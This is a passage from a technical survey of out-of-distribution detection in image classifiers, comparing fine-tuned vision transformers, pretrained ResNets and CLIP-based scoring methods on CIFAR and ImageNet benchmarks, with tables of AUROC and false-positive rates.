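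The best earlier method scored 90.1%. It trains a network on the normal class alone to predict how a picture has been rotated and whether it has been shifted, then treats pictures on which the network does badly as anomalies. Nearest neighbours on the ImageNet features scored 92.5%. The difference varied by class, with AUROC rising from 77.5% to 93.9% for airplanes but falling from 96.5% to 93.6% for horses. The nearest-neighbour detector also kept most of its accuracy with only ten normal pictures, since all it needed from them was their positions in feature space.

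Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *PANDA*, asked whether fine-tuning could improve these features further. With a single class there is nothing to classify, so they trained the network to pull the features ψ(x) of all normal pictures towards a fixed centre c, by minimising

L = Σ ‖ψ(x) − c‖²

The network can reach a loss of zero by giving every picture the same features, which would make anomalies impossible to detect. In practice this happens gradually. The features of normal pictures and anomalies both move towards the centre, but the normal ones move faster at first, so the anomalies stand out more in relative terms. Later the anomalies catch up and the advantage disappears.

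One remedy is to stop early, after about 15 passes on CIFAR-10. Another is to add a penalty for changing the pretrained weights:

(λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

In this formula, θ_i is a weight before fine-tuning, θ_i* is its value afterwards, and F_i measures how sensitive the original ImageNet task is to that weight. Weights that mattered more for ImageNet therefore change less. Either remedy raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 96.2%.

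Reiss and colleagues also gave pretrained features to the older orientation-based detector, and its AUROC fell from 90.1% to 86.6%. That detector relies on its network failing to identify the rotation of anomalies. Without pretraining, the network correctly identified the rotation of 94.0% of normal pictures and 51.6% of anomalies. With pretraining, the figures were 92.3% and 61.3%, so the gap shrank by about 11 points. The researchers illustrate the reason with a network trained only on deer, which may use the antlers to tell which way is up and will then struggle with a horse. A network with more general features can use the position of the sky, which works for both animals.

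An AUROC of 96.2% on this task isn't comparable to the same score on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10. With one normal class, the training pictures form a fairly compact group, and most anomalies look nothing like them. For example, a detector trained only on ships has to reject frogs and horses. In CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, the training pictures cover 100 classes of animals, plants, vehicles and household objects, and the detector has to distinguish an outlier such as a cat from leopards, tigers and foxes. That task is easier in one respect, because each training picture has a class label.

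Bergman and colleagues ran one test that lies between the two tasks. They treated nine CIFAR-10 classes together as normal, without labels, and the tenth as the anomaly. Their detector, which used frozen features, had an AUROC of 71.7%. This was ten points above an orientation-based method, but more than 20 points below the detector's result when the normal images came from a single class and were less varied.

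### The vision transformer on the CIFAR pair

In 2021 Fort and colleagues took models pretrained at large scale, fine-tuned them on the ID labels, and tested them on the two CIFAR pairs. They started with two publicly available ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k. One was ViT-B/16, a "base"-sized model that splits images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The other, R50+ViT-B/16, first processes the image with a ResNet and passes the result to the transformer.

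They fine-tuned every layer on the training images of CIFAR-100 or CIFAR-10, using a processor available through Google Colab, an online notebook service. They scored the test images with MSP and the simplest form of the Mahalanobis score, which uses only the final features and no pixel shifts. They used no outliers before the test.

| ID vs OOD | Network | ID accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
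|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/16 | 90.95 | 91.89 | 95.53 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | R50+ViT-B/16 | 91.71 | 92.08 | 96.23 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | 98.10 | 97.68 | 98.42 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | R50+ViT-B/16 | 98.70 | 97.75 | 98.52 |

The previous record on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 was about 85%. An increase from 85% to 96% means the outlier wrongly gets the higher score in 4 of 100 pairs of images instead of 15, which eliminates almost three quarters of the mistakes.

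Most of the improvement came from a better network rather than the scoring rule. On the ordinary ResNets that Sastry and Oore tested, MSP put about 23 pairs in 100 in the wrong order. On the pretrained ViT, it put 8 in the wrong order. With the ViT, MSP, a baseline from 2016, therefore beat the best purpose-built detector by about seven points.

Replacing MSP with the Mahalanobis score then cut the remaining mistakes from 8 to 4. This gain was much larger than in the earlier results, where even the full multi-layer Mahalanobis score, tuned on real outliers, beat MSP by only 0.4 points on this pair. The pretrained features apparently captured what was unusual about the outliers.

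Fine-tuning also mattered. For the pretrained ViT, Fort and colleagues plotted the same three groups that had overlapped in their small ResNet: sunflowers, turtles and cars. Before fine-tuning, the groups were already distinct, but the cars' outlier scores did not stand out. After fine-tuning, each known class formed a tight cluster and the cars got high distances. Tight clusters probably help because Mahalanobis distance is measured relative to the spread within a class. If that spread halves while an outlier stays where it is, the squared distance becomes four times as large.

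### How good is 96%?

The improvement was specific to hard outliers. On CIFAR-100 versus SVHN, where there was little left to gain, the ViT with the Mahalanobis score reached 97.8%, slightly below the 98.4% that Lee and colleagues had reported in 2018 after tuning on SVHN. Against Places365, a set of scene photographs that is harder to separate from CIFAR-100, the ViT reached 94.0%, compared with 82% for the contrastive training of Winkens and colleagues.

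An AUROC of 96% also leaves a fairly high false alarm rate. Fort and colleagues report the share of ID images that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of outliers, which reverses the usual definition of FPR95. On CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, this share was 18.7% with the Mahalanobis score and 37.7% with MSP. If only 1% of images were outliers, roughly 19 in 20 of the Mahalanobis detector's alarms would be false. On CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis score wrongly rejected only 6.9% of ID images.

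Some of the apparent errors came from mislabeled images in CIFAR-10. The two CIFAR-10 images that the researchers' CIFAR-100 model scored as most familiar were a fox labeled "cat" and a kangaroo labeled "deer". Foxes and kangaroos are both CIFAR-100 classes, so the detector was right to accept these images, but the benchmark counted both as mistakes. The researchers also found a tractor, another CIFAR-100 class, among the images labeled "truck".

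Other cases were ambiguous. CIFAR-10's "automobile" class and CIFAR-100's "bus" class both include many vans. A few mistakes on the house numbers were also understandable, since some digits were so wiggly that they looked like worms. Problems like these prevent any detector from scoring 100%, although nobody had measured the highest possible score.

To roughly estimate human performance, Fort and colleagues took the test themselves. Their program showed 20 images at a time, drawn at random from both datasets, and the person clicked on every image that belonged to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Three sessions in April 2021, covering 3,780 images in total, gave AUROCs of 96.1%, 95.7% and 96.0%. The average, 95.9%, is almost the same as the ViT's 96.2%.

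The human subjects had only ten classes to remember, so the comparison does not show that the ViT had matched human ability. The test was also very small, and they were experts who knew what the datasets contained.

The two AUROCs are also hard to compare because the person gave only yes-or-no answers, while the ViT gave each image a graded score. For yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is the average of the share of ID images accepted and the share of outliers rejected, so a human AUROC of 96% means an average error rate of about 4%. At the threshold described above, the ViT rejected 95% of outliers and accepted 81.3% of ID images, an average error rate of about 12%. A different threshold might improve this somewhat. But a graded score normally gives a higher AUROC than any single set of yes-or-no decisions made from it, so a person who only ties with the ViT on AUROC is probably better at the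 task.

Larger models soon passed the human figure. In the version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference, Fort and colleagues added a bigger model, ViT-L/16, which reached 98.0%, and an ensemble of several ViTs, which reached 98.1%. At either score, the detector misorders about 2 pairs in 100. Fort and colleagues also reported gains from showing the detector a few outliers and from applying pretraining to DNA sequences.

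### A parallel result

Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2021) reported nearly the same results in *OODformer*. They fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-B/16 on each CIFAR dataset and scored images by Mahalanobis distance, though with a separate covariance for each class. The AUROC was 96.1% on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 and 98.6% on CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100.

The agreement makes it unlikely that the result depended on a detail of one team's training. Koner and colleagues, for example, trained the network on randomly altered copies of the images, which Fort and colleagues had avoided because they thought it gave worse features. MSP results were less consistent, at 88.9% in one paper and 91.9% in the other for the same model on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10. How a network is fine-tuned seems to affect its confidence more than its distances.

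Koner and colleagues also collected published results for nine earlier detectors. Seven of these had results for CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, ranging from 55.3% to 78.3%, so the new detector appeared to lead by 17.8 points. The list omitted the hybrid model, which held the record at about 85%. The new detector led that model by about 11 points.

On the one-class task with CIFAR-10, their ViT had an average AUROC of 95.7%, slightly below the 96.2% that Reiss and colleagues had reached a year earlier with a pretrained ResNet. The transformer's advantage on the CIFAR pair therefore did not extend to this easier task. Koner and colleagues attribute the ViT's success to attention, which lets the network relate distant parts of an image, while Fort and colleagues attribute it mainly to pretraining, which they think makes a network less likely to rely on shortcuts.

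### Two ways to read the result

Fort and colleagues concluded that they were "essentially closing the gap" between the best existing results and ideal performance. They were referring to both the 96% result and the 99% they reached with a few example outliers. The claim is reasonable for this pair of datasets, because many of the worst remaining errors came from wrong or ambiguous labels. It is less clear what the claim implies about earlier detectors.

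By 2021, pretraining may have superseded efforts to learn better features from a small dataset, but not necessarily the search for better scoring rules. Years of work on special losses and density models had produced a record of about 85%, and plain MSP on a fine-tuned ViT beat it. The orientation-based detector even got worse when it received better features. However, the Mahalanobis score, which is also a purpose-built rule, made half as many mistakes as MSP.

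The other reading is that the benchmark had become too easy to show whether outlier detection had improved more generally. CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 is a single pair of datasets with tiny pictures, everyday classes and some wrong labels. A model pretrained on 14 million photographs may find these outliers easy without being any better at detecting a rare disease or an unfamiliar species. The CIFAR results fit both readings, but if this one is right, the lead of pretrained models should shrink on harder tests, especially where the outliers belong to classes that the pretraining data did not cover.

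## Which part of the recipe produced the gain?

The fine-tuned ViT differed from earlier detectors in at least five ways. It was pretrained on 14 million images, those images were labeled, it used attention layers, all of its layers were fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, and it classified CIFAR-100 much more accurately than an ordinary ResNet. Any of these differences could have improved its outlier detection.

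Fort and colleagues ran further comparisons to find out which parts of the recipe mattered. The table shows their results on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, ordered from lowest to highest Mahalanobis AUROC.

| Network | Labels in pretraining | ID accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-M R50x1 | yes | 87.01 | 81.15 | 81.71 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | no | 88.95 | 81.25 | 88.78 |
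| BiT-M R101x3 | yes | 91.55 | 83.69 | 90.10 |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuning stopped early | yes | 88.71 | 88.82 | 93.05 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | yes | 90.40 | 90.22 | 95.31 |
| ViT-B/16 | yes | 90.95 | 91.89 | 95.53 |

Every pair of rows differs in more than one way, even where the researchers meant to vary a single factor.

### Architecture

BiT, short for Big Transfer, is a family of ResNets designed for large-scale pretraining. Both versions in the table were pretrained on ImageNet-21k with labels, as the ViT was. The smaller one, R50x1, reached 81.7%, below the old record of about 85%. So pretraining on 14 million labelled images and then fine-tuning the whole network is not enough on its own to beat the best purpose-built detector.

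The larger version, R101x3, has more layers and three times as many channels in each. It reached 90.1%, which beats the old record but is 5.4 points below ViT-B/16. The ViT's lead does not come from size, because tripling the channels multiplies the number of weights by roughly nine, making this ResNet several times larger than the ViT.

Fort and colleagues suggest that the architecture may explain the gap, which fits their results. They also suggest that pretraining helps networks like the ViT more than it helps BiT, but they didn't test this. They would have had to train the same networks without pretraining as well, and none of the rows shows results for a network trained that way.

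If architecture does matter, attention is probably not the reason, although Koner and colleagues credited it for their own ViT's success. MLP-Mixer has no attention and came within 0.2 points of the ViT. It also cuts the picture into patches, but it combines them using the same weights for every picture, whereas attention computes new weights each time. Convolution doesn't seem to be harmful in itself, because the hybrid that passes the picture through a ResNet before the transformer scored 96.2%, slightly more than the plain ViT.

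The remaining differences are less obvious and include how each network was pretrained. Jouet, Duhart and colleagues (2023) ran into the same problem in *Combining pre-trained Vision Transformers and CIDER for Out Of Domain Detection*. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 and a pretrained ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-10 and found that the ViT detected outliers better. But the ViT had 87 million parameters and the ResNet 11 million, and they acknowledge that the two kinds of network are hard to compare fairly.

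### Pretraining data and labels

To test whether labels mattered, Fort and colleagues used a ViT pretrained without any. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) had trained it with DINO, the method they describe in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. In DINO, two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same picture. The student is trained to match the teacher's output, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The student also receives small crops that the teacher does not, so it must predict from part of the picture what the teacher computes from most of it. The two copies could match perfectly by giving the same output for every picture. To prevent this, the method subtracts the teacher's average output and exaggerates the differences that remain.

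After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the DINO network was less accurate than the label-pretrained ViT. Fort and colleagues therefore stopped fine-tuning a copy of the label-pretrained ViT when its accuracy roughly matched DINO's. This copy still had a higher AUROC than DINO, by 4.3 points with the Mahalanobis score and 7.6 with MSP. Fort and colleagues attribute the difference to the labels used in pretraining.

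That conclusion holds only if both networks were pretrained on the same images, and they almost certainly were not. Fort and colleagues describe the DINO network as pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but Caron and colleagues write only that they used "the ImageNet dataset", which usually means ImageNet-1k. The model card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts trained models, lists ImageNet-1k, though the site's staff wrote the card, not DINO's creators. If the card is right, the ViT pretrained with labels also had more than ten times as many images, from about 22 times as many classes. The 4.3 points are then the combined effect of labels, data and any other differences between the two training methods.

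The fine-tuning may also have put DINO at a disadvantage. Caron and colleagues fine-tuned their DINO ViT-B/16 to 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 88.95% for Fort and colleagues. In Caron and colleagues' experiment, a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet with labels reached 90.8%, so labels gave no advantage in accuracy there. They did not test outlier detection on these two models, so these results don't show how much labels contributed to the 96%.

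The DINO result does show that a detector can beat the old record without labels or ImageNet-21k. Its AUROC of 88.8% was almost four points higher. Later models pretrained without labels did better, with frozen features from DINOv3 reaching 94.3%. On a much harder test in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, by Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), DINOv3 had the lowest FPR95 of eight networks, at 64.4%, followed by a network whose training included ImageNet-21k labels, at 65.0%. But DINOv3 is also far larger than the 2021 models and learned from about 1.7 billion images, so its results don't isolate the effect of labels either.

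A clean test on the CIFAR pair would need four ViTs of the same design, pretrained on either ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k, with or without labels, and then fine-tuned identically. In *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection*, Müller and Hein (2024) came close to running the half with labels, but with ImageNet-1k as the in-distribution dataset. They tested ViTs of the same design on a set of hand-checked outliers. The best of those pretrained on ImageNet-21k had an FPR95 below 30%, while all of those trained only on ImageNet-1k stayed above about 40%.

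This evidence and the 14-point gain that Hendrycks and colleagues measured in 2019 by pretraining an otherwise similar convolutional network make pretraining data the best supported of the five explanations. It is still unclear whether the extra pictures or the extra classes produce the gain, because ImageNet-21k has more of both.

### Fine-tuning

Fort and colleagues' feature plots suggest that pretraining alone is not enough. The cars were clearly separate before fine-tuning, yet their Mahalanobis distances were ordinary at that stage and became high only afterward.

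The plots show only two dimensions, while the Mahalanobis score adds up distances over all 768 features that ViT-B/16 computes for each picture. If the features of a class follow a Gaussian distribution, half the squared distance from a picture in that class to the class average has a mean of about 384, half the number of features, and a standard deviation of about 20.

Suppose cars differ from that class in only one direction, by three standard deviations. The two groups would look well separated on a plot of that direction, but the difference adds only 3²/2 = 4.5 to the cars' average distance. That is small compared with the ordinary variation of 20, so the AUROC is only about 56%. If fine-tuning shrinks the class's spread in that direction to a quarter and the cars stay where they are, they end up 12 standard deviations away. The difference then adds 12²/2 = 72 to their average distance,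 and the AUROC rises to about 99%.

Real features are messier than this, and the plots cover only three of the 110 classes. However, another result from Fort and colleagues suggests that the frozen features contain the necessary information. A linear classifier they trained on frozen features, with 100 examples of each outlier class, reached 97.7%. The classifier could learn which directions mattered, whereas the Mahalanobis score weights all directions equally after correcting for the spread.

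The early-stopped ViT gives a rough idea of how much the length of fine-tuning matters. Further fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 88.7% to 91.0% and its Mahalanobis AUROC from 93.1% to 95.5%. This is the cleanest comparison in the table because both rows use the same pretrained network, but the extra training changed the accuracy as well as the features.

Müller and Hein tested fine-tuning on many more networks. For every ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the Mahalanobis score detected outliers better after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k than before. But the results depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Other researchers had already fine-tuned these publicly available networks at two learning rates, and Müller and Hein tested them on synthetic patterns such as noise. At a rate of 0.01, most networks wrongly accepted almost none of these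 patterns. At 0.03, every network accepted at least 30% of them, and many accepted far more.

Some of the networks that failed were among the most accurate in the study, at over 84%, while some with only 79% accuracy rejected nearly all the patterns. Müller and Hein suspect that a lower rate better preserves the structure that pretraining gave the features. If so, fine-tuning has to group each class's features more tightly without erasing what the network learned earlier.

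### Accuracy

Perhaps the ViT was a better detector simply because it was a better classifier. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) argued that better classifiers are generally better detectors. They studied open-set recognition, in which a model must classify pictures from known classes and flag pictures from unknown ones. On the small benchmarks then in use, they trained networks on some classes of a dataset, such as six from CIFAR-10, and used other classes as the unknowns. Across datasets and three detection methods, accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting the unknown ones had a linear correlation of 0.95.

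Part of that correlation may come from the datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and to tell apart from unknown digits, while small ImageNet photographs are hard in both respects, so the two measures would rise together across datasets even if accuracy had no effect on detection.

Vaze and colleagues also compared different networks on ImageNet, which removes this problem. In that comparison, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both.

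Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. With unlimited data, the usual classification loss is lowest when the network is perfectly calibrated. They reason that a network with fewer test errors is probably closer to perfect calibration, so its low confidence should be a more reliable warning. The weak point is that calibration is defined only on pictures from the known classes, so a network can be perfectly calibrated on leopards and tigers and still label a house cat a leopard with full confidence.

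Their practical results are harder to dismiss. They improved the ordinary baseline with longer training, more varied image augmentation and other standard techniques, and used the highest logit as the score. This detector set new records on four of six benchmarks. When they gave the leading purpose-built method the same improvements, it performed about as well as the baseline. Much of its reported advantage had therefore come from comparison with a poorly trained classifier.

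Within each family of networks, accuracy could also explain the results on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10. The larger BiT is more accurate than the smaller one and detects outliers better, and the same is true of the fully fine-tuned ViT compared with the early-stopped one.

Between model families, higher accuracy does not reliably bring better detection. The larger BiT is more accurate than the plain ViT, but its Mahalanobis AUROC is 5.4 points lower. It is also 3 points below the early-stopped ViT on that score, although the early-stopped ViT is almost 3 points less accurate than the BiT. The hybrid of ResNet and ViT is about as accurate as this BiT (91.7% against 91.6%), but its AUROC is 6 points higher with the Mahalanobis score and 8 points higher with MSP.

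The evidence is even clearer with the datasets swapped. Fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the smaller BiT and the Mixer had nearly the same accuracy, 97.5% and 97.6%, but their AUROCs against CIFAR-100 with MSP as the score were 85.9% and 96.3%. In Sastry and Oore's tests, an ordinary ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 reached an AUROC of 86.4%, although such networks classify only about 94% of CIFAR-10 correctly. Pretraining therefore made the smaller BiT a more accurate classifier without improving its AUROC with MSP.

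Vaze and colleagues noticed that the ViT detected unknown classes better than expected from its accuracy, but noted that its pretraining had included some of the "unknown" categories.

### Varying only the training method

To isolate the effect of accuracy, researchers need networks that share an architecture and a training dataset. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, collected 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet-1k but with different methods, and tested 21 scoring rules on eight sets of outliers.

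More accurate networks tended to be better detectors up to the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, 76.2%, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the relationship disappeared or slightly reversed (−0.08). Most of the less accurate networks were trained to resist adversarial examples. Several of the more accurate ones owed their accuracy to techniques such as blending two training pictures and their labels. Krumpl and colleagues found that strong use of these techniques compresses the features and narrows the range of the top logits, so familiar pictures and outliers overlap more.

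This does not necessarily contradict the near-perfect correlation that Vaze and colleagues found among ResNets. Those ResNets differ in size, and a larger network may both classify more accurately and learn better features for detection. Krumpl and colleagues held size constant, so any gain in accuracy had to come from the training method.

Their results also make it possible to estimate how much accuracy could help directly. MSP had an AUROC of 90.7% when they compared outliers with correctly classified ID pictures, but only 67.7% when they used misclassified ones. If a is the classifier's accuracy, the overall AUROC is a weighted average of the two:

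AUROC = a · AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) · AUROC(misclassified)

A more accurate classifier misclassifies fewer pictures, so its AUROC rises even if it is no better at recognising outliers. Each extra point of accuracy adds about 0.23 points of AUROC. The ResNet of Lee and colleagues classified 78.3% of CIFAR-100 correctly, and the ViT classified 91.0%. If the same gap held between an ordinary ResNet and the ViT, this effect would account for about 3 of the roughly 15 points by which MSP improved. The other 12 or so would have to come from better separation of the outliers.

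This effect also depends on the scoring rule. For Gram matrices, the two AUROCs were practically identical at 89.7%, so extra accuracy brings no such benefit with this rule. Particular pairings of training method and scoring rule explained 21% of the variation in Krumpl and colleagues' results, much more than either did alone. The study is limited here because it includes no network with large-scale pretraining and its main experiments cover only ResNet-50.

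*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) tested both convolutional networks and fine-tuned ViTs, and varied the training method and the ID dataset. The researchers measured how close each network came to neural collapse, a pattern in which the features of images in the same class cluster tightly around their average and the class averages spread out evenly. The same scoring rules tended to work best for networks with similar geometry, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for performance on the ID task.

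Geometry of this kind predicts which rules will do comparatively well on a network, but not how well the best one will do. This geometry may help explain why the Mahalanobis score was much more useful on some of Fort and colleagues' networks than on others. Using it instead of MSP on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 added 7.5 points for DINO, 6.4 for the larger BiT, 3.6 for the ViT and 0.6 for the smaller BiT.

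## How much does it help to tell the detector about the outliers?

The ViT that reached 96% on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 was given no information about the outliers. Fort and colleagues also measured how much a few example outliers would improve detection, with two practical situations in mind. A team that needs very reliable detection may be willing to collect some outliers. A team that regularly retrains its model can add each outlier it catches to the training data, so that the next version recognises similar ones.

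### A few example pictures

The original outlier exposure trained a network to be unsure about a large, varied collection of unrelated pictures. Few-shot outlier exposure, as Fort and colleagues call their version, uses a handful of pictures from the same classes as the test outliers. It works as follows, with K known classes and O outlier classes:

1. Run the ID training pictures and the example outliers through a pretrained ViT and record their features.
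2. Train a linear classifier on those features, with one output for each of the K + O classes.
3. Score a new picture by adding up the probabilities of the known classes: score(x) = Σ p(y = c | x), for c from 1 to K.

The example outliers are so few that they could have almost no effect on the classifier's training, so the method repeats each one. The number of repeats is the ratio of ID pictures to outlier pictures, multiplied by the ratio of outlier classes to ID classes (O/K). CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training pictures in 100 classes. With one example from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the number of repeats is (50,000/10) × (10/100) = 500. Each example then carries as much weight as a whole CIFAR-100 class, which has 500 pictures.

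Fort and colleagues tried this on the pretrained hybrid of ResNet and ViT, before and after fine-tuning it on the ID dataset. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Examples per outlier class | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, no fine-tuning | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, no fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.73 | 98.70 | 94.35 | 98.96 |
| 2 | 92.94 | 99.02 | 95.10 | 99.11 |
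| 3 | 93.25 | 99.16 | 95.60 | 99.17 |
| 10 | 95.73 | 99.46 | 96.42 | 99.29 |
| 100 | 97.70 | 99.67 | 97.38 | 99.50 |

The same fine-tuned network had reached 96.2% on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 with the Mahalanobis score and no outlier examples. Adding ten pictures, one per outlier class, removed about two thirds of the remaining mistakes, and adding another 990 improved the result by only one more percentage point.

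Fine-tuning on the known classes mattered more than the number of outlier examples. With fine-tuned features, one example per class worked better than a hundred without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also made the outliers' labels less important, so combining all the examples into a single "outlier" class made detection only slightly worse. The tight clusters that fine-tuning produces probably explain both results, because a few examples are then enough to locate the outliers.

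However, the examples always included every outlier class in the test. The task was therefore close to ordinary classification with 110 classes, and a score of 99% is weak evidence that the detector would catch other kinds of outliers. A detector trained with examples of cats and ships may still accept a giraffe. Leaving some outlier classes out of the examples would have tested this.

Examples also helped on a harder task with DNA. A classifier for ten groups of bacteria discovered before 2011 had to reject fragments, only 250 letters long, from 60 groups discovered after 2016. A hundred examples of each new group raised the AUROC from about 77% to 88% but did not solve the problem.

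### Only the names of the outliers

A team may know what the outliers will be but have no pictures of them. For this case, Fort and colleagues used CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures and their captions from the internet. CLIP has one network for pictures and another for text, and it learned to give a picture and its caption similar features. It can therefore do zero-shot classification, which means classifying a picture by comparing it with a list of class names, without any training on those classes.

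To turn CLIP into a detector, the researchers put the names of the known and outlier classes in one list. They applied softmax to the picture's similarities with all the names, then added up the probabilities of the known classes, as in the few-shot method.

Suppose the known classes are leopard and tiger, and the outlier classes are cat and dog. The numbers below are invented similarities, already scaled for softmax.

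| Picture | leopard | tiger | cat | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leopard | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| A cat | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

With only the two known names, the probabilities always add up to 1, so a detector can't use their sum and needs another score, such as the top probability. This is e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁵) = 0.73 for the leopard and e⁴/(e⁴ + e²) = 0.88 for the cat, so the cat looks more normal than the leopard. With all four names, the known classes receive a total of (e⁶ + e⁵)/(e⁶ + e⁵ + e⁴ + e¹) = 0.91 for the leopard but only (e⁴ + e²)/(e⁴ + e² + e⁶ + e³) = 0.13 for the cat. The order reverses because most of the cat's probability now goes to the extra names.

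The real results show the same effect.

| ID vs OOD | AUROC, ID names only | AUROC, with outlier names |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 69.49 | 94.68 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 89.17 | 94.68 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 93.05 | 99.67 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 96.90 | 99.95 |

On CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, giving CLIP the names of the ten outlier classes reduced the pairs it ranked wrongly from about 31 in 100 to 5. The model and the pictures were the same in both cases, so the whole gain came from the names. Without them, CLIP did worse than an ordinary ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, which reached an AUROC of 77.1% with MSP. When the outliers were house numbers, the only outlier name given was "number".

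When CLIP is given the class names of both datasets, the AUROC is exactly the same whether CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 serves as the outliers. The probabilities of the 110 names add up to 1, so the score for one dataset is 1 minus the score for the other. Swapping the datasets reverses both the scores and the roles of the pictures, so every correctly ordered pair stays correctly ordered. Neither dataset is "unknown" any longer, because CLIP is sorting pictures between two lists of names.

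Fort and colleagues also tried a second list that contained no information about the outliers, made by putting "the opposite of" in front of each known name. The AUROC on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 was 61.4%, lower than with no second list. This suggests that the names have to describe the actual outliers, but the test is weak because CLIP may treat "the opposite of leopard" almost the same as "leopard".

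### When is this knowledge realistic?

Developers can realistically name outliers in advance when the likely ones are few and familiar. Someone building a camera to recognise pet cats and dogs at a door, for example, can list foxes and raccoons. Developers can realistically provide examples of outliers once a system has been running for a while and people have checked some of its mistakes.

The assumption is much less plausible for a rare disease or a newly discovered species, where the danger comes from cases nobody has thought of. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, object that a list of outlier names is usually unavailable. On the CIFAR benchmark, the list was also complete and contained nothing irrelevant. A real list would miss some outliers and include others that never appear, so 94.68% is closer to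 an upper limit for this method with that CLIP model than to a forecast of how well it would perform in practice.

### Maximum concept matching

Ming and colleagues therefore proposed a CLIP detector that needs only the names of the known classes. They put each name into a sentence such as "this is a photo of a leopard" and measured the cosine similarity s_i between the picture's features and those of the sentence. Their score, maximum concept matching or MCM, is

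MCM(x) = max over i of exp(s_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

This is MSP with similarities in place of logits and a temperature τ, which they set to 1. CLIP's similarities are typically about 0.3 for a matching name and 0.1 for the others. With one match among 100 names, the score is 0.0122, barely above the 0.01 that equal probabilities would give. As in ODIN, though, the ranking of pictures depends almost entirely on the gap between the best match and the average.

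The softmax still makes a large difference. With ImageNet-1k as the ID dataset, Ming and colleagues tested four outlier sets, one of species photographs, two of scenes, and one of textures. MCM had an average FPR95 of 42.7%, compared with 69.1% for the highest raw similarity. Its AUROC was 90.8%, better than the 88.3% they measured for a ViT of similar size fine-tuned with Fort and colleagues' method. But training still helped with CLIP, as a linear classifier on its frozen features reached an AUROC of 92.3% with the energy score, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits.

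They also built a near-OOD test from full-size photographs, with ten ImageNet classes as ID and 20 similar classes as outliers, such as dogs versus wolves. MCM reached 98.7%, but the test has only ten known classes, so it resembles CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100, which is easier than the reverse.

### A long list of generic words

*Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) returns to adding names, but without assuming that anyone knows the outliers. Its method, NegLabel, searches WordNet, a large dictionary database, for the 10,000 nouns and adjectives whose text features are least similar to those of the known classes. The score is the same summed probability as before, with these "negative" words in place of the outlier names. To limit the damage when a word matches an ordinary picture, NegLabel divides the words into 100 groups,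 computes the score for each group and averages the results.

Most of these words have nothing to do with any particular outlier. Jiang and colleagues explain why the words can still help by treating each one as a weak yes-or-no test. Suppose an ID picture matches any given negative word with probability 1%, and an outlier does so with probability 1.2%. With 100 words, the expected numbers of matches are 1 and 1.2, and this difference is much smaller than the standard deviation of about 1. With 10,000 words, the expected numbers are 100 and 120, and the standard deviation is only about 10, so they differ by about two standard deviations.

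This calculation assumes that the words are independent, which they aren't, and that new words are as useful as old ones. In practice, the AUROC on ImageNet-1k rose from 91.6% with 1,000 words to 94.2% with 10,000, then fell to 92.7% with 50,000. At its best, NegLabel had an FPR95 of 25.4%, compared with the 43.9% that Jiang and colleagues list for MCM.

Their further tests show that this gain depends on several choices:

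| Version of NegLabel | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version, with the phrase "The nice ⟨name⟩" | 94.2 | 25.4 |
| With "A photo of a ⟨name⟩" instead | 91.3 | 36.8 |
| With 10,000 random WordNet words | 92.0 | 34.7 |
| With words chosen from English Wikipedia titles | 88.2 | 47.8 |

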